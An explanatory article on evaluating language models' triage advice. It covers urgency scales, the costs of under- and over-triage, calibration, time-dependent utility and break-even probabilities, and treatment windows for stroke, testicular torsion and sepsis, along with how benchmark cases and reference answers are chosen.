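# Can language models reason about the cost of waiting in time-critical decisions?

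## Triage, urgency and the two kinds of error

Triage is sorting patients by how soon they need care and what kind. Nurses do it at the entrance to an emergency department, clinics do it when they read patients' messages, and people do it at home when they decide whether a symptom can wait until morning. Many people now put these questions to a language model, a program such as ChatGPT that replies to text with text.

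*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 914 cases for testing language models, includes an internet post about a headache that was shown to a panel of emergency physicians. Most of the panel would have let the patient monitor it at home. At least one would have sent the patient to an emergency department immediately, as would another physician who reviewed the case later and worried about an acute bleed. Waiting a week would do no harm if this was the patient's usual recurring headache, but a bleed in the brain would call for an ambulance. The compromise, a clinic visit the next day, may be the best choice for a headache that has slowly been getting worse, but it would delay treatment of a bleed by a day. In 70 of the cases, the physicians' ratings ranged from home monitoring to the emergency department.

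A language model can identify a condition correctly and still misjudge how soon the patient needs care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In one case, a 36-year-old man with asthma is wheezing and has used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. The physicians who set the correct answer judged that he should go to an emergency department immediately. In most runs, the service recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, often while correctly describing an asthma attack.

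### Scales of urgency

Acuity is how urgently a patient needs care, and in practice it is a level on a fixed scale. Ramaswamy and colleagues used a four-level scale that suits people at home, and Linzmayer and colleagues adopted it:

- A: stay at home and keep an eye on the symptoms
- B: make a routine appointment with a doctor in the coming weeks
- C: get an urgent appointment, within 24 to 48 hours
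- D: leave for the emergency department now

Each level implies a place of care as well as a deadline. Linzmayer and colleagues told their physicians that the choice between C and D depends partly on whether an outpatient clinic could do the necessary tests or the patient needs a hospital's laboratory, scanner, monitoring or immediate treatment. So a D can mean that a delay of minutes matters, or that the scanner the patient needs is in a hospital.

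Hospitals use finer scales for patients who have already arrived. The most common in the United States is the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels, with 1 the most urgent. Under the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), a nurse works through four questions in order. A patient who needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing, gets level 1. A patient who is at high risk of getting worse, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress gets level 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the visit will use. Two or more gives level 3, one gives level 4, and none gives level 5. Any number of blood tests counts as one resource, but a blood test and an X-ray count as two. Last, the nurse checks the vital signs. In an adult, a pulse above 100 or an oxygen saturation below 92% is a reason to reconsider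 the level.

ESI levels 3 to 5 measure expected workload among patients the nurse considers stable, so assigning them correctly is weak evidence that a model can judge how long a patient can wait. ESI also sets no waiting times, unlike the Australasian, Canadian, Manchester and Hong Kong scales. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) tested a model on the Hong Kong scale, whose target waiting times for its five levels are 0, 10, 30, 120 and 180 minutes.

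On any of these scales, acuity describes the patient's risk at the time of the assessment, not how the illness will end. Someone with dangerously low blood sugar can be level 1 on arrival and still go home from the emergency department. Acuity also shouldn't depend on how full the department is. According to the Emergency Nurses Association, nurses in crowded departments had tended to assign levels to match the available beds, and in 2023 the association cut wording from the second ESI question to discourage this.

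### Where models meet the question

Consumer chatbots are the setting with the most users and the fewest safeguards. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages are about health care, and OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten of ChatGPT's health conversations happen outside normal clinic hours. At those times, the choice is often between waiting until morning and going to the emergency department. No clinician reviews the answer before the patient sees it, and most users have no laboratory results or vital signs to enter.

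A model can also sort the messages that patients send to a clinic, where staff can still review the queue. In a 2024 test, *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages*, ChatGPT classified 150 messages to kidney specialists as non-urgent, urgent or emergent, and matched the physicians' answer on 140 of them in each of two rounds. The messages were invented and the model is long out of date, so the score is weak evidence of how well current systems perform.

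Wong and Wong gave DeepSeek-V3 nurses' notes from 236 emergency visits in Hong Kong, covering the complaint, the patient's condition on arrival, vital signs and relevant history. Patients in hospital triage are already in the building, and the model's answer affects their place in the queue. A wrong triage level may delay their care by minutes or hours, while wrong advice to someone at home can delay it by two days.

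### Who pays for each error

Under-triage means assigning a patient less urgency than the reference answer, which is the answer a test counts as correct, usually because a panel of clinicians chose it. Over-triage means assigning more. In the first round of the kidney test, ChatGPT made ten errors, six of under-triage and four of over-triage. Its score of 93% counts all errors equally, so it would have been the same if all ten had been missed emergencies.

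The harm of under-triage falls on the patient, mostly as delayed care. In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) studied 5,929 adults at 21 Californian emergency departments. All had one of three time-critical conditions: bleeding around the brain, a tear in the wall of the aorta, or a major heart attack (STEMI). They estimated that nurses had under-triaged more than a third of these patients.

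Under-triaged patients with a torn aorta waited 17.6 minutes longer for an order of heart-slowing medication and 64 minutes longer to leave the department for definitive treatment. For under-triaged patients with bleeding around the brain, the order for blood-pressure medication came 33.3 minutes later, though evidence that lowering blood pressure early helps these patients is limited. Fewer than half of the patients with a torn aorta came in with chest pain, and an unusual presentation could slow both triage and treatment. Even after the statistical adjustments, the triage level may therefore not have caused the whole delay.

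Sax and colleagues found no meaningful delay for heart attacks. Nurses in those hospitals follow a protocol for rapid electrocardiograms, which were typically ordered within five minutes, whatever the patient's triage level. A good routine can keep a triage error from delaying care, but a person at home who has just read that they can wait until tomorrow has no such routine.

Over-triage mostly harms other people. The patient loses an evening and perhaps a lot of money, but the department loses a bed and staff time. Wong and Wong point out that this worsens crowding, which is associated with worse outcomes for patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues call the risks asymmetric, because under-triage can lead to a death while over-triage mainly increases the use of health care. That is fair for one patient at a time, but in a full waiting room, whenever a nurse moves a patient up unnecessarily, someone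 else waits longer, and some of those people are ill. Deciding how many needless referrals to accept to avoid one missed emergency requires a value judgment as well as medical knowledge.

### Counting the errors

An invented example illustrates the usual measures. Of 1,000 patients who consult a model, 50 have an emergency. The model refers 45 of these to the emergency department, along with 190 of the other 950.

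| | Referred | Not referred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Other patients | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 235 | 765 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of emergencies that the model catches, here 45 of 50, or 90%. The miss rate is the share it doesn't catch, 5 of 50, or 10%. The false-alarm rate is the share of the other patients whom the model refers, here 190 of 950, or 20%. For comparison, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* that nurses using the ESI had a sensitivity of 66% for critically ill patients across 5.3 million visits.

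Of the 235 people the model refers to the emergency department, 45 (19%) have emergencies. Of the 765 it does not refer, 5 have emergencies, or about one in 150. Accuracy is a poor guide to this performance. The model is right about 805 of the 1,000 patients (80.5%), while a model that never referred anyone would be right about 950 (95%) but miss every emergency.

The 19% also depends on how many of the patients are emergencies. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 patients were emergencies, and that the model kept the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate. It would refer 450 emergencies and 100 others, so 82% of its referrals would be correct. Test collections often have a similarly high share of emergencies. In *AcuityBench*, 262 of the 527 cases with a single agreed level are emergencies. The share is presumably far lower among people typing symptoms into a chatbot, so a model will raise more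 false alarms for each emergency it finds than it did in the test.

### Ranking patients and stating probabilities

Suppose that, instead of only deciding whether to refer each patient, the model gives each one a probability of being an emergency, and a clinic refers everyone above some threshold. One threshold produces the table above. A lower one might catch 48 of the 50 emergencies with 380 false alarms, and a higher one might catch 40 with only 95. The model's assessment of each patient is the same in all of these cases, and the results differ only because whoever set the threshold was more or less cautious.

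Discrimination is how well a model ranks urgent cases above less urgent ones, whatever the threshold. Researchers measure it by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold and taking the area under the curve, the AUROC. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen emergency above a randomly chosen other patient. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, 50 emergencies and 950 other patients make 47,500 such pairs. Joining the points for its three thresholds with straight lines gives an area of about 0.90, so the model ranks the emergency higher in roughly 42,700 pairs.

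Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match what happens. If the model gives 100 patients a probability of 30% and about 30 of them turn out to be emergencies, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 10 do, it overstates the danger. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every probability by 100 does not change the AUROC. In the example, the 1,000 patients would stay in the same order, but none would have a probability above 1%, so a clinic that refers at 10% would refer no one. The right threshold, the break-even probability, depends on how bad a missed emergency is relative to a needless referral. It works only if the model is calibrated, so that about 10% of the patients given a probability of 10% turn out to be emergencies.

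Recent models show this mismatch. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked several models for the probability that a patient needed emergency care, using the cases from Ramaswamy and colleagues. The models ranked the cases well, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99, but most gave poorly calibrated probabilities. The AUROCs are slightly inflated because all 64 emergencies were variations on two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). When the researchers added textbook emergencies and counted borderline cases as emergencies, the AUROCs fell to 0.88–0.94.

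### The parts of the ability

To reason about waiting, a model has to recognise urgency in a description, predict how the illness will develop over the coming hours, and estimate how much harm a later start to treatment adds. In the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health under-triaged none of 128 runs of textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis. The emergencies it did under-triage were asthma and ketoacidosis, where the danger depends on how the illness will progress. In one asthma reply it named the slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, but then reasoned that this did not prove immediate respiratory failure. Two illnesses are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that a model can spot a warning sign without understanding what it means for the course of the illness.

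The next step, choosing an action, depends on values. Yamin and colleagues observe that two clinicians can agree on the probability of an emergency and still recommend different actions because they weigh the two errors differently. The researchers therefore asked each model for its probability and its recommendation in separate queries.

The model then has to communicate the choice. Linzmayer and colleagues ran every case twice, once asking the model for a letter from A to D and once letting it reply freely. A second model judged how urgent the free replies sounded. In emergencies, these replies often began with mild advice, such as contacting a doctor, and listed the reasons to go to an emergency department only further down, and a frightened person may well stop reading before reaching them.

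Finally, the advice has to change as time passes. A nurse can change a patient's ESI level if they get worse in the waiting room, but a chatbot learns of a change only if the patient comes back and types it in. The nearest substitute is safety-net advice about which changes, within what time, should make a waiting patient seek care. For the headache, that would mean telling the patient to go in at once if the pain suddenly became severe or became the worst they had ever had.

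## Working out what a delay costs

The cost of delay is the expected harm added by treating a condition later instead of now. It can be small even when the condition is severe. Many cancers are deadly, but starting treatment a day later rarely changes the outcome. Testicular torsion, in which a testicle twists and cuts off its own blood supply, almost never kills anyone, yet it can destroy the testicle within hours. A one-day delay therefore adds more expected harm for torsion than for most cancers.

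*Time-Critical Action* (Horvitz and Seiver, 1997) describes an experimental program for helping paramedics decide which accident victims to move first. In one example, an unconscious motorcyclist most likely had severe, permanent brain damage, an injury for which speed rarely helps. The program also gave a 0.1 probability of bleeding inside the skull, and a patient with that kind of bleed does benefit from reaching a trauma centre immediately. The reason to hurry therefore came almost entirely from the 10% chance of a bleed rather than from the most likely diagnosis. Similarly, the possible bleed determines how long the patient with the headache can safely wait.

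### Treatment windows for three conditions

Estimating the harm from a delay requires knowing the disease's natural history (its course without treatment) and how much treatment still helps at each point along that course. The treatment window is the period in which treatment helps enough to be worthwhile.

Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain, and the drug alteplase can dissolve the clot. *Effect of treatment delay, age, and stroke severity* (Emberson, Lees and colleagues, 2014) pooled the records of 6,756 patients from nine randomised trials of the drug. It defined a good outcome as no significant disability three to six months after the stroke.

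| Time from onset to treatment | Good outcome with alteplase | Good outcome without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 hours | 32.9% | 23.1% | 9.8 points |
| 3 to 4.5 hours | 35.3% | 30.1% | 5.2 points |
| More than 4.5 hours | 32.6% | 30.6% | 2.0 points |

The last difference is small enough to be chance. The drug's benefit shrinks as delay grows, but you can't see this by looking only at treated patients. The alteplase column barely changes from top to bottom because patients with severe strokes entered the trials earlier, so the early group was worse off to begin with, as the column without alteplase shows. The decline appears only in the difference between the columns. The trials assigned the drug at random but not the delay, so some of the decline in benefit could still reflect differences between early and late patients, although it remained when Emberson and colleagues adjusted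 for age and severity.

*Timing and outcome prediction of intravenous thrombolysis in posterior circulation stroke* (2026) used Austrian registry records of strokes towards the back of the brain. Clot-dissolving treatment had a clear time advantage up to 122 minutes after onset, and the advantage was gone by 282 minutes. These figures are weaker evidence than a randomized trial would give, because a registry has no untreated group chosen at random.

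The usual treatment for testicular torsion is surgery to untwist the testicle. JournalFeed's *Testicular Torsion Salvage at 24 Hours?* summarises a review of 30 studies with 2,116 patients. The testicle survived in 97.2% of patients when the torsion had lasted up to 6 hours, 79.3% at 7 to 12 hours, 61.3% at 13 to 18 hours and 42.5% at 19 to 24 hours. The survival rate was 24.4% on the second day and 7.4% after that. During the first day, it fell by about three percentage points per hour of delay.

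*A nomogram for predicting risk factors of testicular salvage after testicular torsion* (2024) cites studies showing a much steeper decline, with the success rate falling to between 0 and 10% after 12 to 24 hours. Survival is also hard to define. *A systematic review and meta-analysis revealing realistic outcomes following paediatric torsion* (MacDonald, Kronfli and colleagues, 2018) points out that reported losses often reflect the surgeon's decision to remove a testicle, not whether it would have survived. The nomogram paper also reports that the testicle later shrinks in 16% to 48% of patients who keep it, and *Degrees of Testicular Atrophy Following Orchidopexy for Testicular Torsion* (2023) found significant shrinkage after as little as four hours of symptoms. Survival figures therefore understate the harm of a short delay.

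Most of these studies also use past hospital records, in which the time of onset is what the patient or a parent remembered. In one study covered by *Trends in the Management of Testicular Torsion* (2025), patients arrived after a median of 72 hours, and nearly 90% of them lost the testicle.

The effect of delay is hardest to measure in the third condition, sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give antibiotics to stop the infection. Seymour, Gesten and colleagues (2017), in *Time to treatment and mortality during mandated emergency care for sepsis*, studied 49,331 patients at 149 hospitals in New York State. Each additional hour before antibiotics was associated with 4% higher odds of dying in hospital. About 23% of the patients died, and at that risk, 4% higher odds means an increase of about 0.7 percentage points in the chance of death. When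 the first set of measures (blood cultures, a lactate test and antibiotics) took six hours, mortality was about 3 percentage points higher than when it took less than one hour.

Each hour of delay in completing these measures was associated with 5% higher odds of death in the sicker patients, who needed drugs to keep up their blood pressure, and 2% higher odds in the others. The association also depended on the treatment. Seymour and colleagues found no link between mortality and the time taken to finish a first infusion of fluids, though they warn that confounding affects this result most.

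Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first, and those patients are the most likely to die, which makes delay look safer than it is. But a hospital that is slow with antibiotics may be slow with everything else, which makes delay look more dangerous than it is. Seymour and colleagues calculated that a hidden factor could explain away their result only if it were at least twice as common among patients whose care took an hour longer and raised the odds of death by more than 35%. They also had no data on whether the first antibiotic was the right one for the infection.

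Statistical adjustment can't always solve the problem. In the single hospital studied in *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock* (2026), many of the sickest patients couldn't be compared with similar patients who got antibiotics late, because doctors routinely gave antibiotics to patients that sick.

Estimates for sepsis therefore vary widely. *The early antibiotic therapy in septic patients* (2014) cites an early finding that survival fell by 7.6% with each hour of delay, a much steeper decline than in New York, though the two groups of patients may not be comparable. A later meta-analysis of 11 studies found no significant benefit from giving antibiotics within three hours. According to *Adverse effects of delayed antimicrobial treatment and surgical source control in adults* (2022), that analysis relied on observed death rates, while another that included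 risk-adjusted results found fewer deaths after early treatment.

The shape of the curve relating delay to risk is also uncertain. *Delays to Antibiotics in the Emergency Department and Risk of Mortality* (2024), a study of 19,515 children, found higher mortality when antibiotics took longer than 330 minutes. In the single-hospital study of adults, the risk rose more steeply after about three hours. Both results suggest that some hours of delay add much more risk than others, so multiplying an average hourly rate by the length of the wait could give a badly wrong estimate.

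### Utility that falls with time

These studies measure different outcomes: disability, a lost organ and death. Comparing them with each other, and with a wasted evening in a waiting room, requires a common scale. Decision theorists use utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the person concerned. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 1991) makes utility depend on time. It uses the equivalent of u(A, H, t) for the utility of taking action A when the patient's true condition is H and the condition began a time t ago. For example, operating on a torsion has a much lower utility after twenty hours than after two.

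To put numbers on the curve, they ask a decision-maker to imagine having the illness and choosing between two options. One is ordinary treatment at time t, with its uncertain outcome. The other is an imaginary cure that works instantly with probability 1 − p and kills instantly and painlessly with probability p. The value of p at which the person has no preference measures how bad it is to be treated at time t.

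Suppose someone would accept a 1.0% risk of death to escape the illness if ordinary treatment came at once, and a 2.8% risk if it came an hour later. The delay raises the risk they would accept by 1.8 percentage points, or 18,000 micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death). That is 5 micromorts per second, a rate that Horvitz and Rutledge call the micromort flux. It allows a direct comparison between losing a testicle and a risk of death, but the answer depends on who is asked. In their examples, Rutledge, an emergency physician, was the only source of medical expertise.

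They used two main kinds of curve:

- linear: u(t) = u(0) − ct, where every hour costs the same amount
- exponential: u(t) = u(0)e^(−kt), where every hour costs the same share of what is left

If u(0) is 1 and k is 0.1 per hour, u falls exponentially by 0.095 in the first hour and by only 0.039 in the tenth. Curves can also be joined together. For torsion, a straight line would fit the survival figures for the first day, followed by a flatter one. The steepness can also vary between patients with the same disease, and Horvitz and Rutledge experimented with adjusting it for age, heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen.

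Horvitz and Seiver used such curves to define the expected cost of delayed action. For each possible action, one multiplies its utility under each condition by the probability of that condition, and adds up the results. The cost of delay is the total for the best action now minus the total for the best action at time t:

cost of delay = max over A of Σ p(H) u(A, H, now) − max over A of Σ p(H) u(A, H, t)

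If the right action stays the same throughout the delay, each disease adds to the expected harm of waiting by its probability times the rate at which its harm grows. A 1% chance of a disease whose harm grows by 0.1 per hour adds as much as a 10% chance of one whose harm grows by 0.01 per hour, so a list of likely diagnoses is a poor guide to how harmful waiting would be.

The formula assumes that somebody takes the best action after the delay. Horvitz and Seiver also give a version that allows for mistakes at that point. This version is more realistic for patients at home, who may misread a warning sign or stay in bed.

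They also distinguish three shapes of cost. Under urgency, the cost grows throughout the wait. With a deadline, it stays low until a certain moment and is high afterwards. With an uncertain deadline, nobody knows when that moment will come. The torsion figures look like urgency, while the study of children with sepsis suggests something closer to a deadline. Rules often set a deadline even when the cost rises gradually. In 2014, European guidance recommended alteplase up to 4.5 hours after a stroke and the American approval stopped at 3, but Emberson and colleagues modelled a gradual decline in benefit that continued through both limits.

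When the cost of waiting doesn't rise at a constant rate, the cost of another hour depends on how many hours have already passed. A patient who wakes up in pain can't say when the pain started, so Horvitz and Seiver average the cost over the possible starting times.

### The break-even probability

The arithmetic is simpler for a single decision about whether to send someone to the emergency department. Let p be the probability that the patient has an emergency, F the cost of a needless referral, and M the cost of a missed emergency. Both costs are relative to the right decision for that patient, so a correct decision to send them or keep them at home has zero cost.

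- Expected cost of referring the patient: (1 − p) × F
- Expected cost of not referring: p × M

The two are equal when (1 − p)F = pM. Solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p* = F / (F + M)

Escalation has the lower expected harm when the probability of an emergency is above p*, and staying at home does when it is below. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless referral, p* = 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9%. For example, suppose one of 11 patients has an emergency. Referring all 11 causes ten needless visits, which is as bad as the one missed emergency that results from referring none.

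The cost ratio, M to F, is partly a value judgment, but it also contains an assumption about time. A missed emergency does harm by delaying treatment, and the harm depends on how long the delay lasts.

### Adding the length of the wait

Suppose an invented disease slowly destroys an organ, and each hour without treatment adds one percentage point to the chance of losing it. If losing the organ counts as a harm of 1, each untreated hour adds 0.01. A needless visit to the emergency department counts as 0.002, so it is as bad as a 0.2% chance of losing the organ. A patient has an 8% chance of having the disease. By the end of the wait, it will be clear whether they have it, so they will go in only if they need to.

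- Going now costs 0.92 × 0.002 = 0.00184, because the visit is needless 92% of the time.
- Waiting t hours costs 0.08 × 0.01 × t = 0.0008t.

Waiting and going now are equally good at t = 0.00184/0.0008, or 2.3 hours. A shorter wait is better than going now, and a longer one is worse. If the harm grew a tenth as fast, by 0.001 per hour, the patient could wait up to 23 hours. Even if the probability of disease and the eventual loss were the same in both cases, the patient whose harm grows faster should go in this evening, while the other can wait until morning.

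In the break-even formula, M is now 0.01 × t for the fast version of the disease and 0.001 × t for the slow one. This gives a different cost ratio, and a different break-even probability, for each wait:

| Length of the wait | Fast disease: cost ratio | Fast disease: break-even | Slow disease: cost ratio | Slow disease: break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5:1 | 16.7% | 0.5:1 | 66.7% |
| 12 hours | 60:1 | 1.6% | 6:1 | 14.3% |
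| 36 hours | 180:1 | 0.6% | 18:1 | 5.3% |

A patient with an 8% chance of having the disease should wait if the wait is an hour, whether the disease is the fast or the slow version. If the wait is 12 hours, they should go in now if it is the fast version and wait if it is the slow one. If the wait is 36 hours, they should go in now for either. With a fixed cost ratio of 10:1, the break-even probability is 9.1%, so this patient would wait in all six cases, which is the wrong choice in three of them.

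So a fixed ratio works only if the disease and the wait are always about the same. On the four-level scale, choosing C over D means a delay of 24 to 48 hours, and the bottom row of the table shows the midpoint of that range. Anyone who infers a model's cost ratio from its answers has the same problem, because a single number mixes the model's values with its beliefs about time. A model might seem far more cautious about one illness than another just because it has correctly judged that one progresses faster.

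The straight line is also a simplification. If there were a deadline at six hours, waiting five would do almost no harm, but waiting seven might mean losing the organ. An exponential curve would put more of the harm in the first hours and shorten the safe wait.

### What waiting can gain

In the example, waiting was useful only because the patient would know more afterwards. Their symptoms might get worse, fade or move to a place that better indicates the cause, or a test result might arrive. If they learned nothing in two hours, they would face the same choice two hours further into a possible illness. The saving would halve to 0.00092 if the wait spared only half of the patients without the disease a visit, and the longest worthwhile wait would fall from 2.3 hours to 1.15.

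Sepsis guidelines make a similar trade-off. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) recommends antibiotics immediately, ideally within an hour, for possible septic shock or probable sepsis. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, it suggests a rapid investigation first, and antibiotics within three hours if the concern remains. If infection is unlikely and there is no shock, it suggests withholding antibiotics and watching the patient closely. In CHEST Physician, Kathryn Pendleton, who directs an intensive care unit, describes this as a move away from an absolute first-hour rule to one based on risk. Antibiotics have side effects and encourage resistance, so it is useful to find out that a patient doesn't need them.

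The guidelines rate the evidence behind all of these time limits as very low certainty, which fits the disagreement between the studies. *When might we consider using the newer β-lactam agents as empirical therapy*, a review from August 2026, still describes the link between antibiotic timing and mortality as controversial.

The harm from a delay also depends on where the patient waits. Horvitz and Seiver include the patient's care during the delay in the utility of acting later. Three hours in a hospital bed, with nurses checking the blood pressure, are much safer than three hours at home, even if the disease and the time to antibiotics are the same. The sepsis guidelines allow some patients to wait because somebody is watching them, so a chatbot can't apply the same time limit to a patient who is alone.

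Horvitz and Rutledge built a program called Protos that could take minutes to calculate a probability. At each step, it compared the expected benefit of a more exact answer with the expected harm from the extra delay. In one case, a patient had very low blood pressure and a racing heart, caused by either heart failure or low blood volume. Fluids help a patient with low blood volume but can kill one with heart failure, and drugs that remove fluid do the reverse.

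Under its standard assumptions, Protos calculated for 115 seconds, until further work couldn't change the answer, and then recommended treating heart failure. When the researchers lowered the patient's blood pressure, Protos made the benefit of that treatment decay eight times as fast and gave the same recommendation after 30 seconds, while some doubt remained. In some other cases, a small change in a utility's rate of decay was enough to change the recommended treatment. This sensitivity is worrying when medical data leave the rate of decay as uncertain as it is for sepsis.

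Information that is already available may not be worth the time it takes to read. In *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, Horvitz and Barry (1995) applied the same theory to engineers monitoring the Space Shuttle's engines. The computer already had all the sensor readings, but the engineers needed time to read them, and a slow decision during an engine fault could lead to the loss of the engine. Horvitz and Barry therefore tried to show only the readings that were worth the delay. A chatbot that asks a patient with stroke symptoms ten careful questions has the same problem, because the answers may improve the diagnosis but the treatment window is closing while the patient gives them.

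### When delay has already eroded the benefit

The longer a patient would have to wait, the lower the probability that justifies going in now. But if the delay has already happened, the probability needed to justify treatment can go up. Horvitz and Rutledge show why. Treatment often harms people who don't have the disease, and the break-even probability for giving it is

p* = harm to a patient without the disease / (that harm + benefit to a patient with it)

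As the benefit shrinks with delay, p* rises, so the doctor has to be surer of the diagnosis to give the same drug. Suppose that giving alteplase to someone whose symptoms have another cause does a tenth as much harm as treating a stroke early does good. The threshold is 1 in 11 at first, 1 in 6 once the benefit has halved, and 1 in 3 once the benefit is down to a fifth.

The benefits in the stroke trials fell by roughly these proportions, from 9.8 percentage points to 5.2 and then 2.0, but the drug's danger did not. Within seven days, 2.7% of patients given alteplase had fatal bleeding in the brain, compared with 0.4% of the others, and Emberson and colleagues found that the relative increase was similar whether patients were treated early or late.

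Going to hospital still makes sense when the threshold for treatment is higher, because an assessment carries little of the drug's risk and can show whether the remaining benefit is worth having. For a twisted testicle, an operation after 20 hours still saves about four in ten, at least in the short term, although doctors commonly learned that the testicle survives for six to eight hours at most. JournalFeed argues from the newer figures that patients who arrive after that limit still need an emergency assessment and a surgeon's opinion. A language model that had learned the old limit might tell such a patient that it was too late to save the testicle and that a clinic appointment would do, when each further hour was still lowering the chance of saving it.

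## Choosing test cases, correct answers and scores

To test whether a model would send a patient with a twenty-hour-old torsion to a clinic instead of a hospital, researchers need a case that describes such a patient, a reference answer that says to go to the hospital now, and a score that treats the clinic appointment as a serious error. They choose all three before any model answers, and their choices can make the same model look safe or dangerous.

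### Where the cases come from

Most tests use vignettes, short written patient cases. The writer controls every detail, so they can include rare emergencies as often as needed and create two versions of a case that differ by a single symptom. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, wrote 50 vignettes about ten conditions, including torsion. Each condition had both emergencies and milder cases, so a model couldn't do well by reacting only to the name of a disease. Some vignettes also contained a misleading cue, such as a patient who plays down the pain.

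But vignettes are tidier than what patients write. One widely reused set of 45, which Semigran and colleagues published in 2015, includes a man with a swollen eyelid whose physical examination is otherwise normal. Someone typing at home has no examination to report. Varying one detail at a time can also break the links between details that exist in real patients. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* (Kopka, Napierala and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of chest pain with shortness of breath, which most likely means a heart attack at 85 and a panic attack at 20, so changing only the patient's age may also change the right answer.

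Kopka and colleagues built an alternative set of cases from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer medical questions. They drew at random from 8,794 posts until they had 45 whose mix of symptoms matched what people enter into symptom checkers. Laypeople, symptom checkers and language models all did better on these posts than on the 2015 vignettes, with odds of a correct answer 1.5 to 2 times as high. Their errors were also more likely to be over-triage, and the ranking of the tools changed. So a model's accuracy on one set of cases does not reliably predict its accuracy on another, or even whether it will be more accurate than another tool.

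Forum posts have weaknesses too, because nobody can examine the writer, ask a follow-up question or find out what happened next. Kopka and colleagues also excluded posts that gave too little detail, needed a picture or ran to more than 1,000 characters, so even their set is tidier than the forum's posts as a whole.

Clinic staff already know the patients who message them, so a test can include the medical record with the message. But real messages are private, so researchers often have to use synthetic ones. Hospital records describe real patients and include measured vital signs and what happened later. But they cover only people who decided to come in, which leaves out anyone who wrongly stayed at home, and they contain only what a clinician chose to write down.

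The wording of a case also matters. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote patients' descriptions in a more emotional or colloquial tone while trying to keep the medical facts the same. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, from 91.7%. Some rewrites may have accidentally changed the facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis on only the cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. In this analysis, averaged across all types of rewrite, including some that altered or removed the patient's gender, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2, while the physicians' accuracy barely changed. Those models are old now, but a test with one wording per case would miss this weakness in a new model too.

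### What counts as the correct answer

Researchers usually get their reference answers (the reference standard) from a panel of clinicians. The comparison is fair because the panel can work from the same description as the model. Linzmayer and colleagues told their physicians to imagine that a stranger had described the situation, and to choose the advice they would give based only on that description. A panel can also rate invented cases, which have no outcome to check.

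Clinicians disagree about which answers are correct. In the test by Gourabathina and colleagues, three physicians answered yes-or-no questions about each case, such as whether the patient needed to be seen in person, and the majority answer counted as correct. Individual physicians matched that standard 90.5% of the time. If they were the same physicians who had voted, more than a quarter of the decisions must have been split two to one, since each split counted one of the three as wrong. GPT-4o's score of 91.7% is therefore weak evidence that it was better than a physician, because it may only have agreed with the majority slightly more often.

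A written guideline is more consistent than a panel, and anyone can check how it led to an answer. However, it can also favour a tool that follows the same rules. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (Ilicki, Edman and colleagues, 2025) tested a Swedish symptom checker on cases where telephone triage had gone wrong. The official reports did not give the correct advice, so three clinicians worked it out from the national triage guidelines. The checker uses fixed rules based on those guidelines, and it matched the clinicians' answer in 91% of trials. This mostly shows that the checker applies its own rules correctly. The researchers also had ties to the checker's company.

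The triage level that a nurse assigned, taken from hospital records, can serve as the correct answer. This requires no extra data collection, but it treats the nurse's mistakes as correct. The records also show whether the patient turned out to have a dangerous condition, needed intensive care or died, and these outcomes can serve as a standard too.

Scoring decisions by their outcomes can mark a good decision as wrong. Suppose a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless referral, so referring a patient is better when the chance of an emergency is above about 9%. If a hundred patients each have a 10% chance and nothing in their descriptions tells them apart, referring all of them is right. About 90 will turn out not to have needed it, and a test based on outcomes would count those 90 cases as over-triage. If another hundred patients each have a 2% chance, keeping them all at home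 is right, but about two will have an emergency, and the test would count those two as missed.

A patient who recovers because of quick treatment may look in the record like someone who was never in danger. Whether a hospital admits a patient can also depend on how many beds are free and on the hospital's usual practice.

Still, a panel can't correct a mistake that its members share. If they still believed in the old limit of six to eight hours for torsion, they might mark a clinic appointment as correct for the patient at twenty hours, and only data on what happened to such patients would reveal the error. Outcomes are most useful when collected from many patients, because one bad outcome is only weak evidence that the advice was unreasonable. With a break-even probability of 9%, a model should keep only patients below that risk at home. If 150 of the 1,000 patients it kept at home had emergencies,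 either its estimates or its threshold must be wrong.

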